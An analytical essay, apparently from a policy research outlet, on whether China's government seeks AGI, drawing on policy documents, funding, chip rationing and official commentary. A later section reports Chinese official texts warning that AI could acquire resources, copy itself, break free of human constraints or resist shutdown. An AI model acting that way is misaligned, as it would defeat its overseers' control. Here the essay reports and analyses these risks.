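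The Politburo, a group of about two dozen senior Communist Party leaders, meets in private, and state media then publish a summary, or "readout". Officials across the country study any new phrase in it. The State Council, China's cabinet, may turn the phrase into a national plan. Ministries then write plans for their own sectors, provinces and cities write local versions, and Party newspapers explain what the phrase means.

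Local plans can set higher targets than the national plan they follow. In August 2025 the State Council published *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually known as the AI+ plan. It aims for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar products to pass 70% by 2027. That December the city of Chongqing issued its own version, *重庆市推动"人工智能+"行动方案* (2025), which aims to pass 70% in 2026 and 80% in 2027.

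Chongqing's officials were not necessarily more optimistic about AI than the State Council. American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition* explains that local officials win promotion by delivering visible results in sectors the central government has chosen, so they compete to go further. In July 2025 Xi Jinping complained about this, asking whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles.

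Words spread in the same way. At a Shanghai conference in July 2026, Xi raised the question of how humans should live with machines that begin to think. Within a day, the state news agency Xinhua repeated it in a commentary, *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026). In August, Chen and Gu (2026) opened their *Global Times* article, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts*, with the same question, and a Party journal in Jiangsu province printed professors' answers to it. One professor, Tang (2026), wrote in *作答人工智能发展的时代之问* that AI already reasons more rigorously than the best human brain and that people could never choose to live under its rule. All of these texts go back to one speech, though someone who counted articles would see a sudden official interest in thinking machines.

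### One term with two meanings

In April 2023 the Politburo stressed the importance of developing 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). This is the standard Chinese translation of AGI, but *tongyong* means "for general use", so the term can also mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that can translate text and write code.

In early 2025 the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China was racing to AGI. The believer argues that the Politburo, which used this term months after the release of ChatGPT, must have been discussing human-level AI because everyone else was. The sceptic replies that a *People's Daily* article soon explained the term by contrasting general-purpose AI with specialised AI, and said the general kind was still in its early stages.

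The sceptic has the better evidence here, because such articles tell officials how to interpret a readout. But the article can't show what Politburo members had in mind. They may have discussed human-level AI and still preferred a milder explanation in public.

China's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 encourages researchers to explore ways of developing 通用人工智能, a term translators still disagree about. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Paul Triolo describes this as exploring artificial general intelligence (AGI). In the same collection, Johanna Costigan translates the term as "general-purpose AI" and points out that American definitions of AGI usually stress human-like intelligence instead.

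Readers can often tell what the term means from what the writer contrasts it with. The 2023 article contrasted it with specialised AI, so the term was about how many tasks a system can do. *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (Peng and Zeng, 2026), a *People's Daily* conversation from January 2026, contrasted people's enthusiasm for 通用人工智能 with their attitude to superintelligence. There the term seems to mean a level of ability just below superintelligence, which is much closer to AGI. The five-year plan uses its phrase without such a contrast.

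### The case that Beijing wants AGI

The most detailed argument that China is pursuing AGI is *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, published in October 2025 by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. It traces the goal to the State Council's 2017 AI plan, which listed mathematical models and theory for 通用人工智能 (general artificial intelligence) among its research topics. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that scientists should venture into the unexplored frontiers of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its task is to build agents with the core mental abilities of humans, so "general" in its name can't refer only to versatile software.

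Local governments followed with their own programmes. In May 2023, weeks after the Politburo used the phrase, Beijing's city government promised shared computing power, open training data and research on new paths to AGI, including AI modelled on the brain. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan and held a contest that drew more than 300 teams. In April 2025 Shanghai named several branches of AGI research to support. That month Xi also told the Politburo to seize the advantage in AI.

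CSET reached a similar conclusion from Chinese scientific papers published between 2018 and 2022. Most concerned routine applications, but its researchers also found a significant body of research on technologies that could lead to AGI, spread across many scientists and concentrated around Beijing. They concluded that China's claims to be working towards AGI were genuine.

The institute and the papers are good evidence that some Chinese scientists want to build AGI and that the state pays for some of their work. They are weaker evidence of what the Politburo expects. A government can fund a few hundred researchers even if it thinks they will probably fail, and much of their research would also help a country that wanted only better factory robots.

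Jamestown's account of how the goal developed also has a weakness. It argues that AGI moved from an implicit aim to an explicit one, and says the policies of 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term 通用人工智能. But its own quotation from the 2017 plan contains the term. If the term was there from the start, its later appearances are less of a change. Jamestown also relies on what officials left unsaid, treating Xi's 2018 speech as presupposing AGI without naming it and the 2025 speech as a tacit endorsement.

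Its best argument is that Beijing doesn't have to choose between building AGI and spreading AI through the economy. Sales to factories and hospitals can pay for research, and better models can increase sales. The fact that most policy is about adoption therefore doesn't refute the claim by itself, but it doesn't support it either, because a government with no interest in AGI would also want AI in factories and hospitals.

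### The case for doubt

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that China doesn't appear to be racing towards AGI. They report that most of China's influential policy advisers think today's methods are a promising but probably inadequate step towards AGI, and that there has been no sign of an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. Sheehan thinks China's leaders don't share American observers' habit of asking whether each new result means AGI is close.

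Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese companies that compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical products such as cars. VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026) similarly describes officials as focused on AI that they can monitor and steer throughout the economy.

The most concrete evidence in the ChinaTalk debate is a funding round that followed the Politburo's 2023 statement. The industry ministry added 通用人工智能 to the round, alongside humanoid robots, brain implants and the metaverse. The projects it described aimed to set up data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. By one estimate, China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, so each project would have used about a thousandth of that number. American companies were by then building clusters of 100,000.

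A ministry that believed its leaders wanted human-level AI soon would have asked for more. But the figure shows only how one ministry understood the phrase, or how much money it had. The Politburo may have been disappointed with the result.

ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had the stronger case, particularly about government policy. But it was testing whether Chinese leaders expect AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades, while Jamestown was arguing that such AI is a goal of the Chinese state. Both can be right, because a government can want such AI, fund several routes to it and expect none of them to succeed before 2040. The institute and the local programmes are mostly evidence about the goal, while the 1,024 chips and the lack of a crash programme are evidence about how soon leaders expect to reach it.

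### What the AI+ plan contains

The two sides describe the AI+ plan very differently. Jamestown says the plan "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". A few months before the full plan came out, ChinaTalk's sceptic joked that the AI+ policy meant AI plus "literally anything but AGI".

The dated targets in the State Council's Chinese text (2025) concern adoption and the economy. By 2027, AI should be widely used in six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and global cooperation. Adoption of new devices and agents should pass 70% by then and 90% by 2030. By 2035, China should have entered a new stage of "intelligent economy and intelligent society". None of these targets requires models to reach a particular level of ability. American Affairs slightly misreports the 70% target by applying it to the integration of AI into the six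 areas.

None of the passages Jamestown quotes from the plan contains 通用人工智能 either. They concern AI models for science, companies built around AI, and people and machines working together in public administration. Jamestown interprets such abilities as "AGI-adjacent". The plan does support frontier research. According to CSET's summary, it encourages work on various paths for AI and aims to increase the supply of data, computing power and talent.

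The sceptics therefore describe the plan more accurately. A government that expected AGI by 2030 could have written it, but the number of people using smart devices and agents would have been an odd measure of success for that year.

### The evidence both sides use

| Evidence | As a sign that Beijing wants AGI | As a sign of something else |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of China's plan to provide 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) over five years | A huge sum, announced with every major ministry present | Finance for the whole AI industry, including robots and new materials |
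| The $47 billion third round of the state chip fund | AGI needs chips that America won't sell | So do phones, cars and missiles |
| Chatbot licences that take months | Caution is compatible with belief in AGI | A country in a race wouldn't wait |
| The five-year plan's phrase about exploring general AI | AGI, or something like it, is now in China's main planning document | "Explore" is a weak verb, and the term is ambiguous |
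| Limits on buying Nvidia's H200 chips | China needs a supply that Washington can't cut off | Leaders don't think a few months matter |

The Bank of China's plan is weaker evidence of belief in AGI than its size suggests. It comes to about $28 billion a year, which ChinaTalk compares with the $100 billion a year that the backers of Stargate, an American data-centre project, intended to spend. Much of the Chinese money would also be loans, which the bank expects to get back. A state bank that thought AGI was a fantasy could still lend to a profitable chip company. The best counterargument is that the bank's chairman named computing centres in China's eight data-centre hubs as a priority, although cloud services need computing centres too.

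Beijing set up its first chip fund in 2014, long before chatbots made AGI a common political topic. The third round is larger, but American export controls alone would explain the increase. Any government that relied on foreign chips and lost access to the best ones would spend more on making its own.

The licensing rules are also poor evidence of what the government believes about AGI, because they apply to what companies offer the public. The search company Baidu demonstrated its chatbot in March 2023, then waited months for regulators to finish their rules and approve it. A government could delay a chatbot's release over its possible answers about politics while letting the same company train a much stronger model.

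The five-year plan is more informative about timing when compared with the government's annual work report, which was released at the same political meeting in March 2026 and didn't mention general AI. Costigan infers that Beijing considers general AI a longer-term goal, worth including in a plan that runs to 2030 but not urgent enough for a list of the year's tasks. A change of leaders or policy can't explain the difference, since the same government published both documents in the same month. But the work report is much shorter, so it may have omitted general AI for lack of space.

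AI as a whole has become a much higher priority for the government, as both readings would predict. Martin Chorzempa, an economist who contributed to the DigiChina collection, counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. American Affairs reports a smaller increase, to nearly five times the earlier frequency.

Beijing's handling of Nvidia's H200 chips is the strongest sign that China's leaders don't expect AGI very soon. Wang and Delach report in *Acceleration or Autonomy?* that after Washington allowed the sales, Beijing approved 400,000 chips for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, made other companies wait, and considered requiring buyers to order Chinese chips as well. Commentators in state media accepted that Nvidia's chips were better but warned that Washington could cut off supplies again, as it had with the H20 in April 2025. They also warned that the chips might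 contain hidden means of surveillance, that engineers would come to depend on Nvidia's software, and that Chinese chip makers would lose customers.

These are all reasons to give up speed now for independence later. They make sense if the contest will last for decades, but much less if it will be over in three years. Suppose that, in China's position, 20% of governments that expected AGI within three years would ration the best chips on offer, and 60% of other governments would. The rationing would then lower an observer's probability that Beijing expects AGI within three years from 0.3 to about 0.13, but it would hardly affect the probability that Beijing wants AGI eventually.

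### Scattered chips and other routes to AGI

The sceptics' argument about computing power is harder to assess. ChinaTalk's believer points out that China may lack giant clusters only because export controls keep it from buying the chips. The sceptic answers that the million chips added in 2024 would have filled several clusters of 100,000, but were spread over many small, often underused sites. If so, nobody with the power to combine them thought it worth doing.

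The 2026 plan changes this picture somewhat by calling for a national network to send computing work to data centres with spare capacity. Triolo notes that it also explores building "ultra-large" clusters. But Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China explains the network as a way to get more out of scarce hardware after local governments had built too many data centres. It helps companies find computing power wherever it is, rather than giving all of it to one laboratory. Guizhou province, one of the main hubs, has more than 50 data centres. American Affairs estimates their combined AI capacity at about 47,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, roughly a quarter of what xAI has at one site in Memphis.

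Observers may also be looking for the wrong kind of project. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect AGI to emerge slowly from robots that learn in the physical world, while Americans are more likely to imagine software that rapidly improves itself. If Chinese leaders share their scientists' view, the billions for humanoid robots that sceptics treat as a distraction from AGI could be China's main investment in it. However, China has other reasons to want robots, including an ageing workforce and the world's largest manufacturing industry.

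Company founders have been much clearer about their aims. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, Moonshot's Yang Zhilin and Alibaba's Eddie Wu have all named AGI as a goal, and a leaked transcript of a private investor meeting in 2026 showed that Liang was still committed to it. Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely.

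These statements don't reveal what officials think. Liang met both Xi and Premier Li Qiang in early 2025, while officials were preparing that year's work report, which promoted AI+, wide use of large models, and phones and computers with built-in AI. If Liang argued for an AGI programme, he didn't get one. According to American Affairs, the central government hasn't yet chosen a single approach and is supporting several at once. That seems the best description of the record up to late 2026. It also fits the government's tolerance of open models. Moonshot released Kimi K3 for anyone to download, and leaders would probably have prevented that if they had thought such a model could decide the balance of power.

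### What officials write about losing control

For several years, Chinese official texts have raised the possibility of losing control of AI. In September 2024 the country's cybersecurity standards committee published an AI safety framework. It listed as an ethical risk that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. A second version a year later made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The national emergency plan of February 2025 also mentions AI safety, but much more briefly.

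The Chinese word 安全 in these documents is also hard to translate. CSET's translators explain that it means both safety (protection from accidents) and security (protection from deliberate harm). An official who promises AI 安全 may be thinking of a model that escapes its operators' control, a foreign hacker or a forged video of a politician.

In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six dangers of AI, including a threat to the political regime (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke 2026) reports that the essay's main concern was deepfakes and influence campaigns that could disturb social stability, followed by cyberattacks, and that it didn't mention human extinction. Chen runs China's main civilian spy agency, so these priorities may partly reflect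 the job.

Two months later *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, went much further. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals people didn't expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan considers this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative publication. Some Chinese readers understand the phrase for "intelligence explosion", 智能爆发, more loosely as a burst of progress. That would make the essay less of an endorsement of the theory that AI will rapidly improve itself, but the warning about survival would remain.

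The warning may not describe policy. It takes up one sentence of a long essay that also attacks American export controls and promotes the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The essay appeared three days before Xi met Donald Trump. After the meeting, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. A government preparing for such talks had a motive to sound concerned.

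The essay's remedies are also mild for such a danger. It recommends research on trustworthy AI and on detecting risks, software flaws and deepfakes, along with systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. It proposes that countries start by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disease monitoring, because distrust between them makes anything more ambitious difficult. That is a fair reason, but a writer who thought survival was at stake in the next few years would probably have proposed starting with the danger itself.

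Yet China's leaders don't seem to have used the warning to slow down their rivals. A country that is behind gains if the country ahead stops, so a cynical government would have welcomed Dario Amodei's call in September for slower development. Beijing rejected it, and Thorbecke writes that officials see such talk as "fearmongering". *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) repeated the sentence about human survival on the journal's website on 27 November, a week after the summit. This suggests that nobody senior had objected to the sentence, though it isn't a second judgement. The idea that AI could threaten human survival is now acceptable within the Party, even if the leaders haven't adopted it.

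China's spending offers little evidence that Beijing fears a catastrophe. The Bank of China's trillion yuan, the chip fund and a separate 60-billion-yuan AI fund ($8.2 billion) are mainly for building and using AI, as are the city vouchers that help companies rent computing power. In February 2025, with government support, leading Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign safety institutes, but it can represent China at meetings without the staff of a large testing laboratory. Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy* notes that the AI+ plan calls for AI legislation and better security assessments. Those assessments, however, could cover forbidden political content as easily as loss of control.

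### Observations that would separate the readings

ChinaTalk proposed a test of its own verdict in 2025. If the government or major investors began pooling resources on a large scale while changing their public tone, that could mean China had begun to race. By late 2026 the tone had changed somewhat, but the resources were still spread out. The following developments would be more specific evidence.

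| Development | What it would suggest | What an observer should rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Officials define 通用人工智能 as AI that matches people at most mental work, and set a date | AGI is a goal, and leaders have a view of when it will arrive | A committee copied an academic definition |
| The state moves scattered chips to one site and reserves it for one or two laboratories | Leaders expect AGI soon enough to neglect other uses | The site serves ordinary cloud customers |
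| Beijing lifts its limits on foreign chips while Chinese ones are still worse | Speed has become more important than independence | The purchases are part of a trade deal |
| Officials order companies to stop releasing their best models | Leaders think the models could be decisive, or dangerous | The companies wanted to charge for them |

The work report due in March 2027 will be an early test of Costigan's argument that Beijing sees general AI as a distant goal. The argument will be much weaker if general AI moves from the five-year plan into the list of the year's tasks, with money and a responsible ministry. A mention without money or a ministry would be weak evidence against it, since Xi's speech has made the subject fashionable.

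A rule letting officials halt a model's training, and not only its release, would be the strongest new evidence that China's government fears an AI catastrophe. A government worried only about deepfakes or political dissent has reason to control what the public can use, but little reason to interrupt work inside a laboratory. Those worries also wouldn't easily explain a national exercise in which officials practised shutting down an AI system that resisted its operators, particularly if the government held it in secret and outsiders learned of it only later.
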